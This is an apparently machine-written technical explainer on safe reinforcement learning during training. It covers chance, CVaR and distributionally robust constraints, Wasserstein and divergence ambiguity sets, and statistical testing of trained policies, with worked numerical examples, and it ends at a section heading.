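# Distributionally robust chance constraints for safe reinforcement learning during training

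## Why safety during learning is a separate problem

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing what happens. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the agent may do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning to maximise reward where it is important to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers two different demands, that the agent be safe once training is over and that it also be safe throughout training, including the early period when it knows almost nothing. Distributionally robust chance constraints are a tool for the second demand, because they cap the probability of breaking a safety limit under every probability distribution that is plausible given the data so far.

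### Basic terms

*Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (Kandel and Moura, 2020) uses a simulated test case in which a charger learns to charge a lithium-ion battery quickly. Every 2.5 seconds the charger, or *agent*, observes the *state* (the battery's charge level and an internal voltage) and chooses an *action*, a current between 0 and 46 amperes. The battery moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that rises as the charge approaches a target of 70%. One complete attempt, starting from 20% charge, is an *episode*.

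A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. It may be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The *value function* of a policy gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given state if it follows that policy from then on:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the first state is s ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The expected return J(π) is the average of V^π over the possible starting states, and ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize it.

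The agent does not know in advance how the battery responds to a current, so it has to *explore* by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common scheme, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action that currently looks best. García and Fernández observe that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". The charger's voltage should stay below 3.6 volts, but ε-greedy exploration does not stop a random current from pushing it higher.

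### Keeping cost apart from reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens does not reliably make an agent safe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable even after the fines. The accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a designer cannot work out, before running the algorithm, which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may keep the agent from learning anything. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not limit unsafe behaviour during training.

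The usual alternative is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of the setting above: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function c(s, a), which measures unsafe behaviour separately from reward, and a cost limit L. The problem becomes:

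maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ L

where J_c(π) is the expected total cost, which has the same form as J(π) with costs in place of rewards. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. In the car example the designer now picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it.

Critics of this separation object that someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. Ray and colleagues accept the point but expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues against treating safety as one more reward term, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and a smooth penalty may be unable to represent it.

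### Four requirements on ten episodes

A limit on expected cost is only one way to state a safety requirement. Suppose that a policy's total cost in an episode takes one of these ten values, each equally likely:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 16

Let the cost limit L be 5 and the permitted violation probability η be 0.2. Write C for the cost of an episode.

| Requirement | Condition | Value here | Result |
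|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average of C ≤ 5 | 3 | pass |
| Chance constraint | probability that C > 5 is at most 0.2 | 0.1 | pass |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | average of C in the worst 20% of cases ≤ 5 | (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 | fail |
| No violations | C ≤ 5 in every episode | one episode at 16 | fail |

Small changes to this example alter which constraints the policy satisfies. If η drops to 0.05, the policy fails the chance constraint but still satisfies the expected-cost constraint. If η stays at 0.2 and the worst episode costs 46 instead of 16, the average cost rises to 6 and the policy fails the expected-cost constraint. It still satisfies the chance constraint, which limits how often violations occur but not how large they are. If the worst episode costs only 6, CVaR falls to exactly 5 and the policy satisfies every constraint except the ban on violations.

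With the same L and η, a policy that passes the CVaR test always satisfies the chance constraint. If more than a fraction η of episodes exceeded the limit, every episode in the worst fraction η would exceed it, and so would their average. A ban on all violations is stricter still. *Saute RL* (2022), which trains agents to meet a cost limit with probability one, describes that requirement as much stronger than limits on average cost or CVaR.

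The right safety requirement depends on the harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule that holds at every step to torque limits on a robot arm, dose limits for a patient and voltage limits on a power grid, since exceeding a torque limit even once can ruin the hardware. For a legged robot's falls and a grid's blackouts, it uses a cap on the probability of failure. CVaR is common in finance, where the size of a rare loss matters as much as its frequency.

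It also matters whether a requirement applies to an episode's total or to each step. Suppose the ten costs above count unsafe steps. Eight of the ten episodes contain at least one, so the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step is 0.8, while the expected number of unsafe steps is 3. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "joint chance constraint" for a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time in an episode. Problems with this constraint are hard to solve directly, so some methods limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The expected number is never smaller than the probability, so a limit on it also limits the probability. This can be very cautious, because an episode with 16 unsafe steps adds 16 to the count but is only one failed episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues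 (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise point out that a well-chosen limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of failure, but the two are not equivalent.

The table treats the ten values as a complete description of the policy, but real data are only a sample. A policy that breaks the limit in 30% of episodes has about a 15% chance of showing at most one violation in ten episodes, and an agent early in training may have little more data than that. A distributionally robust constraint accounts for this sampling error by requiring the limit to hold for every distribution in a set around the observed one.

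### Safe learning and safe execution

Each of these requirements can apply to the final policy alone or to every policy the agent uses during training. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) calls the first case safe execution and the second safe learning, and classifies algorithms by which of the two they offer.

Primal-dual methods, a large family, address safe execution but not safe learning. They optimise reward minus λ times cost, where the multiplier λ acts as the collision fine. After each round, the algorithm adjusts λ in proportion to J_c(π) − L, so the fine rises only when the expected cost J_c(π) is already over the limit L. The method may settle on a safe policy, but it has no mechanism for preventing violations along the way.

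Zhang and Weng describe four algorithms as safe during learning as well as execution. Three of them can limit only expected cost: constrained policy optimisation (CPO); a variant that projects each new policy back onto the safe set (PCPO); and interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which adds a term to the objective that falls without bound as the cost nears its limit. The fourth, their own safe distributional policy optimisation (SDPO), learns the whole distribution of costs rather than just the average, so it can also limit variance and CVaR.

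That classification is generous. Mestres and colleagues list CPO and PCPO among methods that generally do not guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout learning. Ray and colleagues tested CPO on their benchmark and were surprised to find that it did poorly compared with primal-dual methods. A tick for safe learning is better read as a description of an algorithm's goal than as evidence that its training runs are safe.

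Safety during training and safety of the finished policy need separate measures. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the finished policy's reward and cost, along with the *cost rate*, which is the average cost over all of training. If an agent crashes once in each of its first 100 episodes and never in the next 900, its finished policy looks perfect, but its cost rate is 0.1 crashes per episode. The cost rate is the more important measure if each crash destroys a robot.

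### When the difference matters

Safety during learning hardly matters in a simulator. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, describes how a failure that would be catastrophic in the physical world leads only to a harmless reset in simulation. This is useful when an algorithm may need millions of trials. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a standard learner trained directly in an environment where steps on grass counted as unsafe. It took roughly 50,000 such steps before it reached top performance. Four other methods took none during training because they trained entirely inside a learned simulator.

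However, even very good simulators do not match reality precisely, so a policy that stayed within its limits in simulation can break them when it first runs on a real machine. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for moving policies from simulation to real machines, is motivated by this gap. Some things are also hard to simulate at all. Ray and colleagues expected that the difficulty of modelling how people behave around AI systems would push training into the real world. Training there can cause real harm, such as charging a battery above its voltage limit, making a robot fall or giving a patient too large a dose.

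An agent training in the real world must avoid unsafe states, but if it starts with no knowledge of its environment, it can only find out which states are unsafe by entering some of them. Kandel and Moura call this a "chicken and egg" problem and conclude that, for conventional algorithms, the first step in learning safe control is to violate constraints. Any method that does better needs prior knowledge, such as a rough model of the system or a policy already known to be safe.

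*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out three goals (a safe final policy, high reward and few violations during training) and notes that the last competes directly with the other two. An action may look dangerous only because the agent has rarely tried it, and an agent that avoids everything uncertain may never find a faster or safer route. A low count of violations during training is therefore not enough to recommend a method, because an agent that does nothing would also achieve it.

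### Origins

Chance constraints predate modern reinforcement learning. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) traces the idea to work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. The first model was a game against nature, in which the plan had to withstand the worst weather an opponent could choose. The modellers found this unsatisfactory because weather does not behave with "clairvoyant malevolence". The company's policy was to meet all demand, but in some weather it could not, and on several occasions it had not. The modellers wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". Charnes and Cooper published the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). A distributionally robust chance constraint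 partly restores the worst-case approach, because it must hold under the worst distribution among those that fit the data.

Early work on risk in reinforcement learning concentrated on what the agent should optimise. In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed choosing the policy with the best worst case. In Heger's example, reproduced by García and Fernández, one policy has a slightly higher expected return than another (311 against 310, leaving out a term common to both) but can return as little as 44. The other always returns 310, so Heger's criterion picks it. The criterion could be too cautious, and it proved extremely pessimistic in a later test on a simulated cliff. In 2005 Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki brought the probability of entering an error state into the objective. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues developed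 learning algorithms for chance constraints and CVaR constraints on cumulative cost.

In 2020, Kandel and Moura applied these lines of work to safe learning. Their method tightens the safety limit by a margin that reflects the worst plausible error in the agent's model, and relaxes the limit as the model improves. They aimed to certify safety on new experience, "not just retroactively, but throughout the entire learning process". The certificate holds under idealised assumptions and does not cover the first episode, when the agent acts more or less at random to collect the data needed to set the margin.

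## Chance constraints that hold for every plausible distribution

The safety margin in Kandel and Moura's method comes from a chance constraint that allows for how little a sample reveals about the true probabilities. An ordinary chance constraint on a cost C is

P(C > L) ≤ η

where P is the true distribution of C. A learning agent does not know P. It has samples, and the obvious estimate of the violation probability is the fraction of them that exceeded L.

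Ten episodes were too few for a reliable estimate in the previous section, and verifying a strict limit takes far more. Ruling out a violation probability above 2% with 98% confidence takes 194 trials without a violation.

The problem gets worse when the agent uses the same data to choose among actions. Suppose it has 20 actions, each with a true violation probability of 10%, and tries each one 20 times. Any given action has only a 12% chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of them shows none is 93%. An agent that looks for an action with no recorded violations will therefore nearly always find one, and will then break the limit 10% of the time. Several fields have their own name for this effect, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists "optimizer's curse", "optimization bias" and overfitting.

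### The formal definition

A distributionally robust chance constraint replaces the single distribution P with an ambiguity set 𝒫, which contains every distribution that is compatible with the data or with prior knowledge:

sup { P(C > L) : P in 𝒫 } ≤ η

The supremum (sup) is, in effect, the largest violation probability that any distribution in the set produces. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information*, note that if the true distribution belongs to 𝒫, every decision that satisfies the robust constraint also satisfies the ordinary one. However, a decision that is safe under the true distribution can still fail the robust constraint if another distribution in the set makes violations too likely. The larger the set, the more safe decisions the agent has to give up, which the literature calls conservatism.

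The definition amounts to a game against an opponent who sees the agent's decision and then picks the worst distribution in 𝒫, but cannot pick the outcome itself. If 𝒫 contains one distribution, the constraint is an ordinary chance constraint. If 𝒫 contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the opponent can put all the probability on a violation, so the constraint rules out any decision that could lead to one. Useful ambiguity sets lie between these extremes.

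### Known mean and standard deviation

The oldest ambiguity sets contain every distribution that matches a few summary statistics. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

Let 𝒫 contain every distribution of C with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where μ is below L. For any number u ≥ 0, a cost of at least L makes C − μ + u at least L − μ + u. Both are positive, so the same holds for their squares. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level by its mean divided by that level. Applied to the squares, it gives

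P(C ≥ L) ≤ E[(C − μ + u)²] / (L − μ + u)² = (σ² + u²) / (L − μ + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/(L − μ), and substituting this value gives Cantelli's bound:

P(C ≥ L) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (L − μ)²)

With μ = 60, σ = 10 and L = 100, the bound is 100/1,700, or 5.9%. The mean and standard deviation alone cannot give a smaller bound, because a distribution with a cost of 100 with probability 1/17 and 57.5 with probability 16/17 matches both and reaches the bound. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 100 with probability only 0.003%. An agent that fits a Gaussian to its data could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 2,000.

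Setting Cantelli's bound to at most η and solving for the margin between the mean and the limit gives

L − μ ≥ σ √(1/η − 1)

| Permitted violation probability η | Margin for every distribution with this mean and standard deviation | Margin for a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.05 | 4.36σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.02 | 7σ | 2.05σ |
| 0.01 | 9.95σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.001 | 31.6σ | 3.09σ |

At η = 0.02, the robust constraint in the example requires a mean cost of 30 or less, while the Gaussian version allows a mean of 79. Some learning algorithms apply Cantelli's bound at each policy update because it needs only the mean and variance of the cost and a short calculation.

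In practice the agent must also estimate μ and σ. *Worst-Case Value-At-Risk and Robust Portfolio Optimization* (El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry, 2003) addresses this problem for investment portfolios. According to Kuhn and colleagues, its ambiguity set allows the moments to lie anywhere between lower and upper limits. If the mean in the example could be anywhere from 55 to 65 and the standard deviation anything up to 12, the worst case is a mean of 65 with a standard deviation of 12, and the bound rises from 5.9% to 10.5%. In 2010 Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye showed how to choose the size of such a set so that it contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

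Moment sets have two weaknesses for a learning agent. The first concerns rare events, which matter most for safety. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) rejects moment sets for these events because sparse data do not yield reliable estimates of the moments. The second weakness appears when data are plentiful. A million samples would determine μ and σ almost exactly, but the 7σ margin would remain even if the samples plainly followed a Gaussian. For this reason, Duan, Fang and colleagues (2017) use a different kind of set in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric*, which keeps shrinking as data accumulate.

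### A ball around the data

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. In symbols,

W(P, Q) = inf E|X − Y|

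where X has distribution P, Y has distribution Q, and the infimum (the greatest lower bound) runs over all ways of pairing them.

Given n samples, the empirical distribution P̂ puts probability 1/n on each. The ambiguity set is a ball around it:

𝒫 = { P : W(P, P̂) ≤ r }

The ambiguity radius r limits how much the opponent can shift the probability distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius of zero leaves only the observed data, while a radius as large as the distance between the two most extreme possible outcomes recovers the full worst case.

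The ten episode costs from the previous section show how the opponent uses its budget. They were 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 16, with a limit of 5 and η = 0.2. One episode in ten already exceeds the limit. The smallest shift that creates another violation moves the episode at 4 just past 5. This moves a tenth of the probability by a distance of 1, which uses 0.1 of transport budget. A radius of 0.1 therefore raises the worst-case violation probability to 0.2, exactly the permitted amount. With a radius of 0.2, the opponent can also push half the probability of the episode at 3 over the limit, which raises the total to 0.25, so the policy fails the constraint.

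Duan and colleagues, who schedule power generation when wind output departs from its forecast, turn this calculation into a formula. They look for an interval from −s to s that contains the forecast error with probability at least 1 − η under every distribution in the ball. For observed errors e₁, …, eₙ, the worst-case probability of an error outside the interval is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/n) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − λ max(0, s − |eⱼ|)) }

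The distance from error j to the edge of the interval is s − |eⱼ|, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. Moving the error out of the interval therefore gains the opponent 1 − λ(s − |eⱼ|), and the opponent leaves the error where it is if this value is negative. The minimum over all λ equals the most the opponent can achieve with a budget of r, so we can search for one number instead of searching over infinitely many distributions.

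A second search finds the smallest s for which the worst-case probability is at most η. The agent can then replace the original constraint, g + error ≤ 0, with g + s ≤ 0. This is a form of constraint tightening. Kandel and Moura use this formula for the errors of a learned cost model. The formula applies when the constraint is linear in the error. Duan and colleagues also rescale the errors to mean zero and standard deviation one before using the formula, then convert the interval back.

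### How large the ball must be

Both Duan and colleagues and Kandel and Moura start from the same expression for a radius that captures the true distribution with confidence 1 − δ:

r = D √((2/n) ln(1/δ))

Here D is the diameter of the support, the largest possible distance between two outcomes. The expression applies to independent samples from a fixed distribution, but the successive steps of a learning agent are usually not independent samples of this kind. For a single uncertain number, the expression is conservative. With d > 2 uncertain quantities, the distance between the sample distribution and the true one can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), so a radius proportional to 1/√n eventually becomes too small. Duan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by reducing each constraint to one or two uncertain quantities.

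The radius is very large for small samples. If episode costs can range from 0 to 16, ten episodes and δ = 0.02 give r = 14.2. A radius of 3.1 would be enough to push all ten episodes over the limit, so the worst-case violation probability is 1. If further episodes had costs in the same proportions, the agent would need about 200,000 episodes in total before the radius fell to the 0.1 that the policy can tolerate.

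Perfect data do not remove the problem. Suppose that an agent's model has made no errors at all, so that every eⱼ is zero, and apply the formula to these raw errors. To break the constraint the opponent must move slightly more than a fraction η of the probability over a distance s, at a cost of ηs. The constraint therefore holds only if

s ≥ r/η

This margin is smaller than D, the largest possible error, only when n exceeds 2 ln(1/δ)/η². For η = δ = 0.02, the values Kandel and Moura chose for their battery charger, that takes 19,560 samples. With fewer samples, the robust constraint is at least as strict as one that guards against an error of D. After 100,000 perfect predictions, the margin is still 44% of D.

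This is a hundred times more data than the 194 violation-free trials that ruled out a 2% violation probability for a single action. But the guarantee from those trials holds only for an action that the agent picked before seeing the results. The ball contains the true distribution whatever the agent decides afterwards, so the agent can use the same data to choose an action or a margin without incurring the optimizer's curse.

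Duan and colleagues found the radius "overly conservative" in their own experiments, with little advantage over conventional worst-case planning for a reasonable amount of data. They attributed much of the excess to D and replaced it with a constant estimated from the spread of the samples. This makes the ball far smaller but weakens the guarantee, because a sample may contain no large errors even when they are possible. In the example with no errors, the estimated constant is zero, and so is the margin.

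Another option is to tune r instead of calculating it from the formula. Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026), in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, did this for power-plant scheduling and staff allocation. Their robust model was more conservative when the training and test data came from the same distribution. When the distributions differed, it reduced total cost by up to 76.5% compared with a model trained to imitate optimal decisions. That baseline also lacked their method of building the constraints into training, so robustness may account for only part of the saving. A tuned radius still protects against every distribution inside the ball, but it doesn't guarantee any particular probability that the ball contains the true distribution.

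Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, base the radius r on the agent's beliefs instead of a sample count. Their agent is unsure which of several environments it is in, and r is proportional to the entropy of its belief, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. The radius falls to zero once the agent has identified its environment. This suits a drone that must find out whether the air is calm, provided the true environment is among the candidates.

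### Two layers of probability

The numbers η and δ limit different kinds of bad luck. With probability at most δ, the data are so unrepresentative that the ambiguity set misses the true distribution, and then the violation probability could be anything up to 1. If the set does contain the true distribution, the next outcome is a violation with probability at most η. Adding the two cases gives

P(violation) ≤ η + δ

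With η = δ = 0.02, the overall probability of a violation is at most 4%, twice what a reader might expect from a "2% chance constraint".

The two kinds of failure also differ in practice. If 1,000 agents each collect one data set and then act on it, at most about 20 may have misleading data, and those agents could break the limit at almost every step. Each of the others has at most a 2% chance of breaking the limit at any given step.

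Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the violation probability. In the perfect-prediction example, the required number of samples grows with 1/η² but only logarithmically with 1/δ. Halving η quadruples it, whereas cutting δ from 0.02 to 0.001 less than doubles it. A designer who wants η and δ to total 4% therefore needs fewer samples with an unequal split. Setting η = 0.035 and δ = 0.005 requires about 8,650 samples, compared with 19,560 for η = δ = 0.02.

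### Conditional value at risk as a substitute

Chance constraints are awkward to optimise because any cost above the limit counts as a full violation, however small the excess. Zymler and colleagues point out that the set of acceptable decisions is typically nonconvex and can even be disconnected, so a solver that improves a decision step by step may get stuck. Many methods therefore limit CVaR instead, which guarantees the chance constraint.

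CVaR is easier to optimise because it replaces the jump at L with a slope. For any level b below L, the quantity max(0, C − b)/(L − b) is never negative and is greater than 1 whenever C exceeds L. Its average is therefore at least P(C > L). Requiring this average to be at most η, and rearranging, gives

b + (1/η) E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ L

Minimizing the left-hand side over b gives the CVaR of C. When the cost is a convex function of the decision, the expression is also convex, so standard solvers can handle it.

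The robust version requires the largest CVaR over the ambiguity set to be at most L. This guarantees the chance constraint under every distribution in the set, but it can be stricter than necessary, by an amount that depends on the set. Zymler and colleagues proved that the two conditions are equivalent for a single constraint when the set fixes the mean and covariance and the cost is a concave or quadratic function of the uncertain quantities, which includes the linear case. In the example with μ = 60 and σ = 10, the worst-case CVaR at η = 0.02 is 60 + 7 × 10 = 130, so L must be at least 130, the same limit that Cantelli's bound gives. The worst-case distribution puts all of its bad outcomes at a single point, so their average equals the mildest of them. Zymler and colleagues also show that the equivalence can fail for convex piecewise linear costs.

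For a Wasserstein ball, the CVaR constraint can be much stricter than the robust chance constraint it replaces. Moving the data within a radius r raises CVaR by at most r/η, and by exactly that much if costs have no upper bound. In the ten-episode example with r = 0.1 and η = 0.2, CVaR is 10 for the data alone and 10.5 in the worst case. The limit is 5, so the policy fails the CVaR constraint even though it satisfies the robust chance constraint.

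The safety margin grows further when several limits must hold at once. The simplest way to keep the probability of breaking any of m limits below η is to allow each a violation probability of η/m. With ten limits and η = 0.02, each gets 0.002, and the Cantelli margin grows from 7σ to 22σ. Zymler and colleagues note that this division can be too cautious, especially when the limits tend to be broken together, because it counts the same bad event several times. They instead use a joint CVaR constraint with adjustable weights on the individual limits, which outperformed two standard approximations in a simulated water-reservoir problem.

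### Divergences and scenarios

A third family of ambiguity sets compares the probabilities of each outcome directly and ignores the distance between outcomes. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) defines these sets through a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ under the reference distribution and qᵢ under an alternative, the φ-divergence is

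Σᵢ pᵢ φ(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Taking φ(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence. The ambiguity set contains all distributions whose divergence from the reference is below some radius.

These sets are convenient for chance constraints because the worst case depends only on the violation probability under the reference distribution. The opponent does best by multiplying the probabilities of all violations by the same factor. A robust constraint is therefore equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint with a smaller η. In the ten-episode example, a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.044 lets the opponent raise a violation probability from 0.1 to 0.2, so a worst-case limit of 0.2 is equivalent to a limit of 0.1 under the reference distribution.

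The drawback of the Kullback–Leibler ball is that an outcome with zero probability under the reference distribution has zero probability under every distribution in the ball, however large the radius. If the highest-cost episode of the ten had cost 4 instead of 16, no episode would have exceeded the limit, and the worst-case violation probability over the ball would be zero. A Wasserstein ball with r = 0.1 would still give 10%, because two episodes came within 1 of the limit. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) also notes that when the reference distribution is a finite list of samples, the divergence ball contains no continuous distributions, although most physical quantities are continuous.

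Ganguly and Křetínský raised the loss from 50 to 1,000 for a disaster that had zero probability under their reference model. The worst-case expected loss over a Kullback–Leibler ball did not change, while over a Wasserstein ball it rose by 807.5. They argue that the Kullback–Leibler ball's insensitivity to such losses becomes a bigger problem during learning, as an agent's model concentrates on familiar outcomes and the probabilities of rare disasters fall to zero. A reference distribution with a smooth tail, such as a Gaussian, avoids exact zeros, but the result then depends on how well that tail matches reality.

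The table gives the largest probability of exceeding the limit in the ten-episode example under each type of set.

| Ambiguity set | Largest probability that C > 5 |
|---|---|
| The ten observed costs, equally likely | 10% |
| Wasserstein ball, r = 0.1 | 20% |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, radius 0.044 | 20% |
| Wasserstein ball, r = 0.2 | 25% |
| All non-negative costs with mean 3 | 60% |
| All costs with mean 3 and standard deviation 4.5 | 83% |
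| Wasserstein ball, r from the formula (δ = 0.02) | 100% |

The moment sets do badly here because the episode with cost 16 raises both the mean and the standard deviation, and many distributions that share those values have most of their costs just above 5. Knowing that costs cannot be negative helps more than knowing the standard deviation. The small balls look better only because their radii are arbitrary. With ten samples, no radius that small gives useful confidence that the ball contains the true distribution.

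The sets also differ in how much computation they need. Cantelli's bound is a single formula. The worst-case CVaR for a general mean and covariance is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves. Handling a Wasserstein ball directly adds variables and constraints for every sample. Duan and colleagues avoid this by computing the interval for the error in advance, so the size of the main problem doesn't depend on the amount of data. With m uncertain quantities, the interval becomes a box with 2^m corners to check, so Kandel and Moura treat each constraint separately.

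The scenario approach uses random samples instead of an ambiguity set and requires the decision to satisfy the constraint at every sample. According to Zymler and colleagues, the method needs no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Calafiore and Campi showed that a number of samples proportional to k/η is enough, where k is the number of decision variables. Cutting η by a factor of ten therefore requires ten times as many samples, compared with a hundred times for the Wasserstein margin in the perfect-prediction example.

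For problems with few decision variables, the scenario approach usually takes less computation. But a neural-network policy may have 10,000 adjustable weights, which makes the ratio k/η 500,000 at η = 0.02. The sample count also applies only when the constraints are convex in the decision variables, and constraints on a neural-network policy are not convex in its weights. The guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the samples, whereas a Wasserstein ball allows for some change in the distribution after the agent has collected its data.

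## Guarantees that cover only the finished policy

A few hundred test episodes can be enough to check one fixed policy after training, far fewer than the nearly 20,000 samples that a useful Wasserstein margin requires at η = 0.02. But by then the violations during training have already happened. Robust training, which prepares a policy for an environment that may later change, has the same limitation because its guarantee covers only the final policy, not the ones the agent used during training.

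### Testing a trained policy

Suppose a policy breaks its limit in a fraction p of episodes. The chance that it gets through n independent test episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that p is below 2% must run enough episodes that a policy with p = 0.02 would get through cleanly at most 5% of the time:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The test therefore takes 149 episodes without a violation. For small η and 95% confidence, the number is about 3/η.

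| Claimed violation rate below | Clean episodes for 95% confidence | Clean episodes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The 149-episode test allows no violations, so it rejects many policies that meet the limit. A policy with a true rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing, and a policy needs a rate of about 0.03% to pass 95% of the time. Running 236 episodes and allowing one violation raises the 1% policy's chance to 32%. But the tester has to choose between the two tests in advance. If the tester plans for 149 episodes, sees one violation and then continues to 236, the policy gets two chances to pass, and a policy with p = 0.02 passes 7.5% of the time.

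### Retraining after a failed test

A policy that fails its test usually goes back for more training, and the next test is harder to interpret than the first. If every new version still has p = 0.02 and is tested on 149 fresh episodes, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 40%. Running 263 episodes per version cuts each version's chance of passing to 0.5%, which keeps the chance that any of the ten passes below 5%.

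In a simulator, the tester can also replay the same 149 starting conditions for every version. But if the developer studies the failures and retrains on them, those test cases become training data. The new policy may have learned little beyond them, so a second run without failures is no evidence that it can handle a new case. Reuse is less of a problem if the developer learns only whether each version passed. In that case, the probability that an unacceptable policy passes in ten attempts is at most ten times 5%, or 50%, and using 263 cases instead of 149 lowers that limit to 5%. If each version is tested on new cases, the developer can study every failure in detail.

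### Candidate selection and a safety test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a test into the learning algorithm itself. The user supplies a function g, which is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and a tolerance δ. If a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

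Only the data is random here, so δ is the chance that an unlucky data set leads the algorithm to return an unacceptable policy.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to select a single candidate that should earn a high reward and is likely to pass the safety test. This selection step takes the form of the test into account, so it can avoid policies that would meet the limit too narrowly to pass, but it has no access to the second part of the data. The safety test uses that second part to check whether g can be shown to be at most zero with enough confidence. The algorithm returns the candidate if it passes and "no solution found" if it fails. It does not try a second candidate on the same test data, because doing so would bring back the retesting problem.

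The statistical tool affects how much data the test needs. Hoeffding's inequality works for the average of any bounded quantity, but after n episodes without a violation it only shows that the violation rate is below √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Showing that the rate is below 2% with 95% confidence then takes 3,745 episodes instead of 149. Student's t-test needs less data but assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithms "Seldonian", and those that rely on approximations like this one "quasi-Seldonian".

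In the reinforcement learning version, the data come from an initial policy already in use, and the new policy must not cause more harm than the initial one. If the initial policy breaks a limit on 10% of days, a new policy that also does so on 10% of days is acceptable.

The candidate does not have to run before the test. Importance sampling estimates its performance from the old records by giving each one a weight, which is the product over its decisions of

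π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

If each of ten decisions in a record has probability 0.9 under the new policy and 0.5 under the old one, the record gets a weight of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. A few such records can dominate the estimate, so the test tends to reject policies that differ greatly from the old one until there is plenty of data.

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common. A standard algorithm whose reward penalized low blood sugar often proposed policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm found safe improvements with one to five months of data, and it never proposed a policy that made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials. By the arithmetic above, its failure rate is therefore below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

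### The worst case over transition models

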